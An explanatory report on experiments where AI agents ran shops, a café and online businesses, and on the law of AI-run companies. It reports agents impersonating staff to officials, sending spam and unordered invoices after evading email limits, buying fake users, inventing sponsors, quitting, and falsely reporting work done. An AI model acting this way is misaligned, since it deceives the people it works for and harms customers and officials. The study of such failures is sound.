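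Accounts differ on how much of Andon Market the AI agent Luna runs. *On Running a Real Business*, a post the shop published in Luna's name, claims that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consults "the Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. One of the clerks told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store and an AI had a checklist. Luna repeatedly mistakes a built-in electrical cover in its photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asks him to pick it up. He still considers Luna a decent manager because it is flexible about time off.

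Some of Luna's mistakes were funny and cheap. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then put 999 of them on sale. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, apparently because of a mix-up with a location menu. It also ordered too many candles, the mistake that gave Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) its title.

Luna also didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It said that mentioning this in a job advertisement would probably put off good candidates. The OECD, an international organisation that monitors harm from AI, classed the shop as an AI incident in *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026). Its reasons included Luna's false statements and the surveillance of workers.

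Customers had trouble too. In June two doctors tried to buy two mugs while Luna was offline, but nobody had authorised the employee on duty or other staff to accept payment. The doctors exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, during which payment links failed and some messages got no reply, and the mugs were broken when they arrived.

When the system works, customers have to pick up a phone and tell Luna what they want to buy. A reporter from the local news site SFGate asked for an Olipop, a brand of soda, and Luna apologised that the shop didn't sell lollipops. The clerk standing there could have sold the soda faster, so the agent adds work in this part of the business.

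### How much the boutique has lost

The best-known figure for Andon Market's losses may be wrong. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays a New York Times report, says the shop was down $62,000 after four months, which would leave $38,000. But Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, published after an employee was dismissed in August, reported that the balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,200. SFGate's reporter, who saw the shop's finances on monitors inside it, put the balance at $60,000 in September.

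The simplest explanation is that $62,000 was the money left rather than the money lost, since it fits just before the other two figures. The Times may instead have included costs outside Luna's budget, in which case both numbers could be right.

None of these accounts states what the budget covers, but it probably includes set-up costs and excludes rent. Petersson described the $100,000 as a limit for creating and stocking the shop, and rent over the whole lease comes to $270,000. An early Bloomberg report, summarised in bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, put the loss at about $13,000 in April, which would leave $87,000. By mid-August the balance had fallen by another $25,800, less than the $30,000 that four more rent payments would have cost. If rent came out of the budget, the rest of the business must have made money. Over the following month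 the balance dropped by only about $1,200, although the monthly rent was $7,500.

Wages seem to be outside the budget for the same reason. Two full-time workers at $20 an hour, for example, would cost about $6,900 a month. On these assumptions, the shop had lost about $69,000 by mid-August including four months' rent, and over $95,000 including wages as well. These estimates are rough because newspapers may have rounded the balance or calculated the early loss differently.

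Luna seems to have considered those costs when it estimated that the shop had to earn about $500 a day, or $15,000 a month, to break even. That is close to the rent and the two wages combined. Sales were much lower. RetailOwner, a site for shopkeepers, reported at one point that the shop had taken in only $2,000 since it opened. SFGate found that revenue was far below even the cost of running the AI model.

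It's unclear whether a person would have done better, because Andon Labs didn't give a human shopkeeper the same premises and budget. Plenty of new boutiques lose money in their first months. A human owner who knew the rent might not have opened a gift shop there, but Luna had no choice of location. The publicity also complicates the comparison, because some people presumably visit only to see the AI.

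Andon Labs never expected a profit, and Petersson has blamed the losses on Luna's leniency and poor business instincts. His co-founder, Axel Backlund, told reporters that Luna could buy stock, set reasonable prices and find staff, but that turning a profit might need "something more strategic". Backlund's account explains the losses better than any single mistake does. The candles and the toilet covers cost little compared with the rent, and the larger problem is that few people want what the shop sells.

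### The first employee an AI dismissed

On 14 August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to fire an employee. The company believed this was the first time an AI boss had done so, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). The title makes Luna's decision sound colder and more independent than it was.

The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the employee also bought snacks with the company card after Luna, the AI manager, had withdrawn permission, and once announced a trip to the store while alone in the shop, to which Luna replied "STOP". Luna had written a handbook with an attendance policy months before, but it was no longer in Luna's working memory.

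Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended firing the worker only after further guidance, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires (2026) reported that Luna advised having a person break the news in conversation. Luna then recommended a replacement who had missed their first interview.

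In a scored test, both the request to review the record and the guidance that followed would count as interventions. Andon Labs acknowledged that Luna had "needed a nudge". The dismissal shows that an agent can apply a policy to a record of lateness once somebody presents them together, but months of inaction suggest that Luna wouldn't have acted without prompting.

Accounts of those months conflict. The Next Web reports that Luna gave escalating warnings and arranged extra training. Entrepreneur reports that staff were late 27 times and that Luna never responded with more than some version of "no worries". The workers also disagree about Luna. One called it the most lenient boss she had ever had, and another told Pirate Wires that this was his easiest job ever. Ynetnews quotes employees who found working for an algorithm "nauseating".

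### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini model and handles hiring, stock and most other management, while human baristas make the coffee. Andon Labs again signed the lease. In *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*, Petersson presents the move as a way to add European bureaucracy to the experiment.

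Reports on the café's performance seem to conflict. PYMNTS titled its article *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. An Associated Press report carried by PBS describes an agent struggling to make a profit, with a little over $5,700 in sales since the café opened. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, drawn from the same report, adds that less than $5,000 remained of a budget of more than $21,000.

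A café can attract plenty of customers and still lose money, so the two accounts don't strictly contradict each other. The balance had fallen by about $16,000, but if it included income from sales, Mona had spent closer to $22,000. Much of that went on one-time set-up costs. An early deficit is normal because a café has to buy equipment before it can sell coffee.

The café's sales of $5,700 were modest. Over four weeks, for example, they would come to about $200 a day, or around 30 customers spending $7 each. Some customers came because they found an AI-run café amusing, and their interest may not last. To judge whether the café could support itself, one would need to know its regular monthly costs, including rent and wages, and its sales after the novelty wears off.

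Mona's ordering mistakes probably hurt the café's results. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first weeks, when Mona bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas explained the problem, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them. PC Gamer also reports that Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and repeatedly made mistakes with the bread order.

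Mona's dealings with the authorities were more serious. It wrote to the alcohol licensing department under the name of an Andon Labs employee because it reasoned that officials would answer a person faster. After someone told it to stop, it did the same under another employee's name. It may have forgotten the instruction or read it as applying only to the first name. A company whose agent did this outside an experiment could be in trouble.

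### Memory, judgment and wanting to please

These failures have different causes, so a better tool may fix one but not another. A useful check is to give the agent the fact it seems to be missing and see whether it then acts sensibly.

If a calendar or notes would have prevented a mistake, the problem was memory. The day after the boutique opened, for example, Luna lost the staff schedule and emailed every employee asking somebody to come in. A note-taking tool only partly fixes this, because the agent has to remember to read its notes. Luna could look up its attendance policy when Andon Labs asked, but had gone months without doing so. The phase-two inventory system in Anthropic's office avoided this weakness by showing Claudius what it had paid for each item without Claudius having to look it up.

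If the agent has the fact and still chooses badly, its judgment is at fault. Claudius kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer told it that people could get the drink free, and Mona proposed the oven after it knew there was no stove. Better research tools helped with narrow questions, such as what a tungsten cube costs, but much less with open questions that no website can answer, such as whether a neighbourhood needs another shop selling candles.

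Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's problems came from its training to be helpful. Developers train models to satisfy the person they are talking to, but a shopkeeper often has to refuse requests. Claudius could explain why the employee discount made no sense, but it went back to offering discounts when people asked for them. Luna approved every request for time off, even when it meant closing the shop. It once offered to send an employee a pay advance by Venmo, although it had no Venmo account. Claudius had invented a Venmo account a year earlier.

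The dismissal involved more than one of these. Luna had forgotten the handbook, but after rereading it, Luna proposed only a warning, so forgetting can't have been the whole problem. Luna may still have hesitated because it was unwilling to upset someone. The hesitation may also have been reasonable, since many human managers would want a formal warning on file first.

Rules curbed this generosity better than a second agent did. An instruction to research the price before replying doesn't depend on the agent's willingness to refuse, but the second agent, Seymour Cash, had to refuse Claudius and mostly didn't. Some failures had nothing to do with the model's character, and an ordinary shop would have fixed them in an afternoon. The doctors couldn't buy their mugs because payment links were broken and an employee didn't have permission to use a till.

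Luna's generosity as an employer is surprising after the Vending-Bench simulation, where Claude models lied to suppliers and held back refunds. The comparison is loose, because the instructions and often the models were different. Petersson expects AI employers to become less generous. He told the magazine Inc., in remarks that Barmann quotes, that developers are increasingly training models to be ruthless in pursuit of goals. A more ruthless Luna might run the shop better but treat its workers much worse.

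Andon Labs intends to replace Luna's model as better ones come out during the three-year lease. A series of models would then run the same real shop, which is rare in this field, although each would inherit the stock, staff and reputation the last one left. In September 2026 the company also announced Pion, the platform it uses to run its own businesses, and opened a waiting list for outsiders who want to have an agent run a company.

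## What happened when AI agents were told to make money online?

An online business doesn't need anyone to restock a fridge or make coffee, so it is closer than Luna's boutique to the test Suleyman first described. A person still has to open the bank account, but the agent can then build a product, advertise it and take payment through a computer. In the summer of 2026, Bottleneck Labs, a small research company, ran two such experiments with real money.

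### One day with a phone app

In July, Bottleneck Labs put GPT-5.6 Sol in charge for 24 hours of GutCheck, a simple iPhone app already in Apple's App Store. According to its write-up, *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the agent, nicknamed Saul, had its own Mac, an email address, $250 in a bank account and $100 on a virtual card. The prompt was "Grow this business as much as possible, now."

Saul began sensibly by checking the cash, users and subscriptions, and it found several parts of the app worth improving. It then decided that finding users mattered more than engineering, which was reasonable because the app had only 61 users. But it couldn't post on Reddit or on Product Hunt, a site where people launch new products, and it ran into login errors when it tried to buy advertisements from Apple and Meta. So it emailed Jeffrey Roberts, who founded a support group for people with irritable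 bowel syndrome, and asked if it could mention the app on the group's forum. Roberts agreed. When a bot check stopped Saul from posting, it asked Roberts to post for it, and he did.

As the deadline approached, Saul turned to worse methods. It sent a lot of unwanted email to people who had tried test versions of the app. To raise the user count, it also ordered 50 testers for $99.50 from TestFi, a service that finds people to try out apps. The campaign gave the testers an incentive to pay for the app, so the business was paying people to become its customers. In the last 12 hours Saul changed the price six times, and it made the app free shortly before the end. It had also lost three hours because its web browser used up the computer's memory, a problem it never noticed.

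The app finished with 66 users and no new revenue. The balance fell from $350 to $250.50, exactly the cost of the testers. The rest of the reported $447 loss was almost certainly the fee for using the model, because Bottleneck Labs included model fees in the losses for its next experiment. That would put the model fee at $347.50, or about $1.08 per million tokens for the 320.7 million Saul read. This rate is plausible because providers usually charge less for text a model has already read. The business itself would then have lost under $100, with more than three quarters of the reported loss spent on using the model to work out how to grow it.

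### Seven models with $300 each

For its second experiment, Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 each and 72 hours, but no existing business. The prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now." According to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026), the agents also had accounts with the online payment processor Stripe and browsing tools meant to get past CAPTCHAs.

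The table shows what four of the models did. Most details about GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse come from etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026), a German trade report on the experiment.

| Model | Business | Search for customers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 | Paid reviews of public software projects | Free reports by email, then 50 invoices | $12,350 billed for work nobody ordered |
| Grok 4.5 | Résumé rewriting | Mass emails to job seekers, then invoices | $81 billed for work nobody ordered |
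| GPT-5.6 Sol | Repairs to companies' web pages | 20 messages, then $58 of advertising | One attempted order for $19, never paid |
| Muse 1.2 | A résumé service | 6,000 fake page views from a free trial | Over 40 hours asleep |

After its email service limited how much it could send, Qwen bought a subscription to another service and sent 113 more emails before that one blocked it as well. It then switched to Stripe invoices, because Stripe emails each invoice to the customer itself, so an invoice would get through where an ordinary email wouldn't. The invoices ranged from $49 to $599. In its recorded reasoning, Qwen considered whether this was too aggressive, then decided it was "a legitimate sales action" because the recipients had already received a free report.

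Grok got around its own email limit the same way. It had collected about 780 addresses from job seekers' posts on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. One of them complained publicly about getting about three emails a day. After recipients complained, Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs and voided all the invoices, which totaled $12,431.

The seven agents sent 2,797 emails between them and earned nothing from anyone else, although Grok did pay itself $5. They spent $359.80 in cash, while the models cost $2,833.35 to run, as etailment reports. That is about $456 per agent. At Qwen's lowest price of $49, an agent would have needed ten paying customers in three days to cover it, and Bottleneck Labs counted only 11 genuine visitors to all seven businesses. (The German report gives GPT-5.6 Sol 48 visitors by itself, so most of those were probably bots.)

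Qwen managed one decent piece of marketing, using a method that gets many human founders their first mention. It offered a programmer a free review of his project, and in return he wrote on X that he had found the review useful.

### Blocked sites, bad decisions and deadlines

The websites and tools were partly to blame. In the July run, Saul had trouble spending its money. The bank's system for issuing cards was broken and didn't give it the security code, a fault that Bottleneck Labs admits it hadn't tested for properly. Saul's session with the other card provider also expired, and Saul mistakenly logged back in with the wrong email address, which led to an empty wallet.

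But limited access can't fully explain the poor results. Roberts got Saul past the bot check on his forum, and the app still gained at most five users from all of the day's efforts. The agents in the second experiment had better browsing tools and found no customers. And unlike a bot check, the email limits would also affect a person who wrote to hundreds of strangers from a new address.

Many of the agents' decisions were bad. Cutting the price of an app doesn't help much if hardly anyone has seen it, and 6,000 fake visitors don't produce any résumé sales. Grok chose résumé writing on the grounds that people would pay for it immediately, which may be true, but a job seeker can get a résumé rewritten by asking a chatbot. Several of the agents were selling work that their customers could have got from a similar model for little or nothing.

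Time pressure explains the cheating better than it explains the lack of sales. Saul bought testers and slashed prices late in its run, when fake growth was one of the few kinds it could still produce by the deadline. But almost every agent in the second experiment chose to sleep for most of its 72 hours. Waiting for replies may justify some of that sleep, but an agent that sleeps for 40 hours in a row isn't making much use of its time.

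According to etailment, Bottleneck Labs took the results as evidence of genuine misalignment, meaning that the models broke legal and social limits to pursue their goal. Qwen's reasoning supports this, since Qwen had thought of the objection to its invoices and went ahead anyway. But the prompt asked only for money and didn't mention any rules. Each model had one run, so nobody knows whether Qwen would do it again or whether another model would have done it on a second try.

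The experiment had no human comparison group, and most human founders would probably also have made nothing in three days. Bottleneck Labs reported on its own experiment and wrote the headlines to attract attention, but it published the full record of every run so that others can check it. A longer repeat seems unlikely because the company plans to run future experiments only in simulation.

### More runs, and more time

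Andon Labs' Make Me a Million-Bench tested more businesses per model. Models from three developers each started five businesses, and all 15 lost money. They included a funeral program printing service and a maker of personalised Santa products. The averages below come from the individual results Andon Labs lists.

| Developer of the model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
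| Anthropic | 11 | $203 |
| OpenAI | 0 | $89 |
| Google | 1 | $256 |

According to AI-written summaries of the results on SnipVote, a news digest, each business had $1,000 and ran for 77 hours, and the OpenAI model lost the least because it avoided spending on advertisements. An agent that did nothing would have beaten all 15 businesses, so the Anthropic model's results are the most promising, even though it lost more than OpenAI's. People bought things from its businesses, which no agent achieved in the Bottleneck Labs experiments. According to one of the summaries, the Anthropic model's revenue was $698, or about $63 a sale, though its businesses would have had to spend about $1,700 to get that.

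In a longer test, Andon Labs had four models run internet radio stations for five months, starting with $20 each. Webmasto's *Yapay zeka ajanları şimdi de radyo yayını yapıyor*, a Turkish report, says that all four used up their starting money and none built a lasting business. Grok claimed to have sponsors that it had made up. Claude objected to working around the clock and tried to quit. Only Gemini found a real sponsor, who paid $45. That is more than twice its starting money, but far less than it costs to run a model day and night for five months.

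So extra time alone isn't enough, at least for an agent that has to attract its own audience. Hobbyists running small public trials have met the same difficulty. In Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk*, an agent called Tally has $100 and 60 days to earn $10,000. Its owner set up the accounts, then left it to choose the product and the price. Tally's rules forbid spam, fake reviews and pretending to be human, which makes this a fairer test of honest selling than Bottleneck Labs' prompt.

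Tally decided to sell a $39 guide to running an agent like itself, and would need to sell 257 copies. By the end of its second day it had 24 visitors and no sales. It had also found another AI selling similar guides, which still showed no revenue after about 200 days. An agent run by Wren Collective chose a similar product, a £5.99 manual about letting an agent act freely with real money, and was waiting for its human operator to unblock the tools it needed to take payments. Two days is too early to judge Tally, but the choice of product is discouraging because these agents are selling advice on a business they haven't yet made work.

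### When the audience is already there

Agents have earned money when someone else supplied the customers. The AI Village is a project where the public can watch several agents use computers and sometimes chat with them. In the summer of 2025, its organisers asked four agents to compete at selling merchandise such as T-shirts. A printing company made each item after a customer ordered it, so the agents didn't have to buy stock. Claude Opus 4 won, and the four shops made roughly $200 in total. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent much of the contest struggling with what it took to be software bugs, though its own misplaced clicks caused many of the problems. At one point it published a plea for human help.

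The small profit in 2025 is less impressive than it looks next to the losses of 2026, because the organisers had chosen the kind of business and the agents already had a following. The novelty of a T-shirt designed by a struggling AI probably helped sales too. The shops also didn't have to pay for the models, which probably cost more than the shirts brought in.

For his podcast *Shell Game*, the journalist Evan Ratliff founded a start-up called HurumoAI in 2025 and staffed it with AI agents that had names, job titles, email addresses and phone numbers. The agents often reported work that nobody had done. The agent serving as technology chief once phoned Ratliff to describe progress on user testing that had never taken place. When Ratliff joked about a company outing, the agents exchanged so many messages planning it that they used up the $30 of credit he had bought to run them.

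The title of Gülen (2025), *A reporter let AI agents run a fake company and chaos followed*, describes much the same situation. The company did produce a working prototype, a program that wastes time on the internet for its user and then reports what it found. This took a lot of management by Ratliff and technical help from a human student. HurumoAI is therefore better evidence of how agents perform as staff than as owners, and its 2025 models were weaker than those in the later trials.

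### Companies that are said to run themselves

By 2026, much larger sums had appeared in stories about companies run by AI. To judge these sums, it helps to know who chose the idea, who brought in the customers, and whether the figure is before or after costs.

Matthew Gallagher started Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online, with $20,000 and more than a dozen AI tools. It had sales of $401 million in 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother)*, and the New York Times checked its accounts. Gallagher said it was also profitable. AI wrote the company's code, produced the images and video for its ads, and answered customers.

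Gallagher did the rest. He chose an idea that other companies had already shown to work, he knew marketing, and he told the reporter that he works on Medvi basically whenever he isn't washing, sleeping or with his children. He also hired his brother and paid contractors for what he couldn't do himself. Medvi shows that a capable person with AI tools can do what once took a large staff. It is little evidence of what would happen if Gallagher gave the tools $20,000 and left them to work alone, which is closer to Suleyman's test.

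Polsia comes closer to claiming that. It sells agents that set up and run companies for its customers, and it has no employees apart from its founder. Indie Hackers' *Growing a fully-autonomus business to a $500k/mo in 3 months* gives the founder's account of its growth. He found the first users by contacting people who had used his earlier projects, then bought advertisements on Meta. The biggest boost came from his own posts about having no employees. He did the work of attracting users himself, and every agent in the Bottleneck Labs trials had failed at that part of the job.

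The $500,000 a month is also revenue, before subtracting the cost of models and advertisements. It is what Polsia takes in, not what its customers' companies earn. If 10,000 people each paid $50 a month, for example, Polsia would take in $500,000 even if none of their companies sold anything. To show that its agents can run a business, Polsia would have to publish the profits of all the companies it runs, including those whose owners gave up.

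Swan AI, which sells agents for sales and marketing, also uses the word "autonomous". In Indie Hackers' *Building an autonomous business and closing in on $1M ARR*, Swan's founder, who had already built and sold two companies, reports growing to 200 customers in 2025 and approaching $1 million in yearly subscription revenue. "Autonomous" here seems to mean that agents do work that a start-up would normally hire people to do, while an experienced founder still decides what the company is for.

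### Truth Terminal's million

The wallet of Truth Terminal, a joking chatbot, passed $1 million in 2024. This is the only case so far in which a sum similar to the one in Suleyman's test has ended up in an AI's name, but the way the money got there means it doesn't pass the test.

Andy Ayrey had trained Truth Terminal partly on long, strange conversations between copies of Claude, and the chatbot took up a joke religion based on a notoriously obscene internet picture. In October 2024 an unknown person created the GOAT coin, named it after the joke and told the chatbot about it. Truth Terminal praised the coin in its posts. Traders liked the idea of a coin with an AI prophet, the price shot up, and people sent the chatbot's wallet large amounts of GOAT and other coins they hoped it would mention.

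A stranger created the coin based on Truth Terminal's joke. The investor Marc Andreessen's gift of $50,000 had made the chatbot famous among people who trade such coins. Most of the million came from gifts that rose in value, and Truth Terminal didn't have to invest the $50,000 to get it. Ayrey also looked after the wallet and screened the chatbot's posts, which would count as many interventions in a scored run.

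Truth Terminal could not repeat its success the way a shop can use the money from one profitable batch of gadgets to order another. Its wealth depended on traders continuing to enjoy the joke, and GOAT later lost more than 90% of its peak value.

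## Who opens the bank account and signs the contracts?

In all the trials with real money, a person or company held the money on the agent's behalf. The owner of Tally, the agent behind Running Unattended, set up its accounts because setting them up involves "bank-side things an AI legally can't do". AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains that an AI can't own money or be a party to a contract in the United States because the law doesn't recognise it as a person with rights and duties. If an agent turned $100,000 into $1 million, the money would therefore belong to someone else.

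### One sale, step by step

Suppose the agent from the earlier example, which buys kitchen gadgets for $6 and sells them for $25, runs an American business. The table covers one gadget's sale, from the founding of the company to the customer's refund.

| Step | Person required | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Form the company | Someone to file the papers, plus a human director if it is a Delaware corporation | Choose the type of company and fill in the forms |
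| Get a tax number | One named individual, the "responsible party" | Prepare the application |
| Open the bank account | An individual to certify the details, and one who controls the company | Collect the documents |
| Order from the factory | Nobody, unless the factory wants a signature | Negotiate and place the order |
| Take the customer's payment | Nobody, once the account exists | Set the price and run the checkout |
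| File the yearly tax return | An officer or owner to sign it | Keep the books and draft the return |
| Refund the customer | Nobody | Decide and send the money |

Most of the steps that require a human come before the first sale. After that, the agent could sell thousands of gadgets before anyone had to sign anything else, unless the bank or the platform became suspicious.

Opening the bank account is the hardest step. American banks follow two federal rules. The first, the eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, requires a human customer to give a name, date of birth, address and identification number. A company gives its name, place of business and tax number, and the bank can confirm that it exists from documents such as certified articles of incorporation. An agent could assemble the information and documents for a company.

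The second rule, the eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, requires the bank to identify two kinds of people behind the company. The first is each individual, "if any", who owns 25 percent or more of it. The second is "a single individual with significant responsibility to control, manage, or direct" the company, such as its chief executive. A company may have no 25 percent owner, but NCUA's *Beneficial Ownership Requirements*, the regulator's guidance for credit unions, confirms that every company has to list someone in the second role. Whoever opens the account also has to certify that the information is accurate.

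Sending a representative doesn't avoid the check. When one person opens an account for another, the customer the bank must identify is the person being represented, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for American bank examiners.

Until February 2026, a bank generally had to repeat the ownership check each time a company opened another account. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that fights money laundering, lifted this requirement in *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026). A bank now has to check only when the company opens its first account there, when the bank learns something that casts doubt on the earlier answers, or when the bank's own risk procedures call for it. An agent may therefore be able to open a second account at the same bank for its advertising money without a person's help, but it still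 needs help with the first.

European Union rules have much the same effect. Under the EU's anti-money-laundering directive of 2015, a bank must identify the natural persons (human beings) who ultimately own or control a company. If it can't find any, it records the company's senior managers instead. It must also identify anyone who acts on the customer's behalf. A 2024 regulation will replace most of these rules from July 2027, but banks will still need a human being's name.

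### How a company can be a person

In law, a person is roughly anything that can have rights and duties. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) calls this the orthodox theory and points out that corporations, cities and even ships already count as persons. A rival view, the bundle theory, treats personhood as a collection of separate abilities, such as owning property or being liable for harm. On that view, something could have a few of them without the rest.

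Companies are legal persons because it is convenient. If a thousand people invest in a factory, a supplier would rather sign one contract with the company than a thousand with its shareholders. The company can also keep its property and debts when its founders retire or die. It has no mind, so the law lets people make its decisions.

An AI agent has the opposite problem, since it can choose a supplier but can't own the goods. The ordinary way to combine the two is for a person to own a company and let the agent run it, though a more radical approach leaves out the human owner.

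### A company with nobody in it

Bitcoin lets software hold and spend money without a bank. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, the law professor Shawn Bayern (2014) suggested giving such software a limited liability company, or LLC. An LLC's owners, called members, can arrange its affairs almost however they like in a contract called the operating agreement.

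A person can form an LLC as its only member and write an operating agreement under which a program's output determines everything the company does. The person then transfers the program to the company and resigns. If the law lets the company continue, it has no members and owns the program that runs it.

The main legal tool for letting an AI make a company's decisions is the company's operating agreement. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, accepts that an AI is not a legal person, but argues that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to any state of a program that people can observe. Suppose the agreement says the company will buy whatever appears in a file called "orders". When the program writes "5,000 gadgets" in the file, the company has decided to buy 5,000 gadgets, much as if a board of directors had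 voted for it.

One objection is that a company with no members will not last. The model LLC law that many states have copied dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern's method needs an operating agreement that can override this rule, and a judge might well refuse to read the law as allowing that. Bayern (2019) answers the objection well by arguing that an LLC could have thousands of members who may act only unanimously. In practice they would never act, so the company would satisfy the rule while leaving the software as free as if there were no members. He also argues that one permissive state would be enough, because American states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state that formed it.

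Shawn Bayern says in *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, Author of Autonomous Organizations* (Cambridge University Press, 2021) that these ideas "already work today", though he admits that everything in law is open to dispute. He relies mainly on the wording of statutes, which is weaker support than a court ruling would be.

Banking rules create a more practical problem. A company without members can truthfully report that nobody owns 25 percent of it, but it must also name an individual who controls it, and there is no such person. An American bank that followed the rules therefore couldn't open an account for the company, even though the company could own gadgets and sue a supplier. Bayern's original essay avoided this problem because the software in it used Bitcoin.

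*Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) argues that companies run by programs would be dangerous. They would do best in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people, since a program doesn't have to fear prison. The program could also hide behind a respectable company name while it traded and accumulated wealth. LoPucki argues that governments, especially in the United States, can't tell who controls the companies they register, and that states and countries competing for registrations have little reason to find out.

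That part of the warning became more relevant in March 2025, when the Treasury dropped a new requirement for American companies to report their owners to the government. That leaves much of the checking to banks, and a program could get past a bank with one human accomplice.

Some other checks are even looser. Bayern points out in *Autonomous Organizations* that nobody in the United States checks birth certificates when recording a deed, so a robot that tried to buy a house might go unnoticed.

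*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a compromise called the A-corp, a company that AIs run but humans own. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Unlike Bayern's company, it would always have human owners with something to lose. The proposal would also tie each AI action to a human principal, so victims would know whom to pursue.

### States that rule out AI personhood

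Several American states have instead barred AI from legal personhood. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022, after its sponsor warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights and brothels staffed by robots, as Liebman recounts. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise personhood in AI, plants, weather or astronomical objects.

AI Frontiers counts four states with such bans, adding North Dakota and Tennessee. Liebman reads North Dakota's law more narrowly, because legislators removed the prohibition before passing it and left only a general definition of "person". Tennessee's law, enacted in April 2026, is also a definition. According to FastDemocracy (2025), it excludes AI, algorithms, software and any type of machine.

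These laws change little for the $100,000 test, since AIs had no legal rights to lose. They mainly stop judges from granting some later. They also don't affect companies, and AI Frontiers points out that they don't address whether something that isn't a person may run one. Bills introduced in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin, which haven't become law, go further. They would bar an AI from, among other things, owning property and holding corporate office. A ban on holding office would stop an agent from being chief executive in name, though a human chief executive could presumably still approve whatever it recommended.

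Supporters of the bans worry that companies would blame their AIs for harm, or that an AI with property rights would accumulate power. The researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that property could make an advanced AI easier to control, because a court can take away money that an AI needs for its goals. Nobody has shown that an AI would respond to a fine this way. Having an agent run a company would be an inexpensive way to test it.

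### When software makes the deal

The factory doesn't need to know that software placed an order. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two programs can form a contract even if no human knew of the terms. Bayern gives the example of a colleague who doesn't know what he earns. A computer calculated his latest raise, so possibly nobody knew the figure, but his employer still has to pay it.

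Scholz (2018) thinks the act is too generous. Its drafters had basic automation in mind, and a court could read it as approving every deal an algorithm makes simply because the deal is electronic. Scholz fears that this would invite fraud and market manipulation, and looks instead to the law of agency, which deals with people who act for others. If a shop assistant orders stock, agency law helps decide whether the shop has to pay. Agency law doesn't fit software neatly, because a legal agent has to be a person, as Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*. An AI "agent" is not a legal agent, and is usually seen as a tool of whoever uses it.

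Suppose the gadget seller means to order 5,000 units and its agent orders 50,000. The company now owes the factory $300,000 instead of $30,000. It can't normally avoid the debt by blaming the software, though it might if the factory knew the order was a mistake. If the company can't pay, the factory usually can't collect from the owner, unless the owner guaranteed the debt or did something wrong personally. Without a company, the owner would owe the whole amount.

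Courts have already dealt with contracts made by simpler software. In 2020, Singapore's highest court decided a case in which a trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault on the exchange. The court held that the exchange had no right to cancel the trades. To decide whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program. That approach works for a program that follows fixed rules, but less well for a language model, because nobody writes down in advance what the model will offer.

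Liability for false statements is clearer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. By the same reasoning, Bottleneck Labs would probably have been liable for the $12,350 in invoices that Qwen sent for work nobody had ordered.

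Liability is harder to establish for harm that nobody intended or could easily have predicted. A victim often has to show that a particular person or company was careless, and AI Frontiers warns that this may be difficult when an agent acted by itself for weeks.

### Payments without a person at the till

Paying has become easier for agents since 2025. That April, Visa and Mastercard each announced a system in which an agent pays with a token, a substitute for the card number that works only within limits the cardholder sets. In September, Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol. Under this protocol, a buyer signs a digital "mandate" in advance, such as permission to buy concert tickets for up to $200 when they go on sale, and the agent can then buy them without the buyer present. OpenAI and Stripe published a rival standard the same month.

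Stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar, remove more of the human steps. In x402, a system the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025, an agent requests data from a website and the site returns a price. The agent pays in stablecoins and gets the data, all within seconds. It needs a wallet, which is essentially a secret key that a program can create without identity documents.

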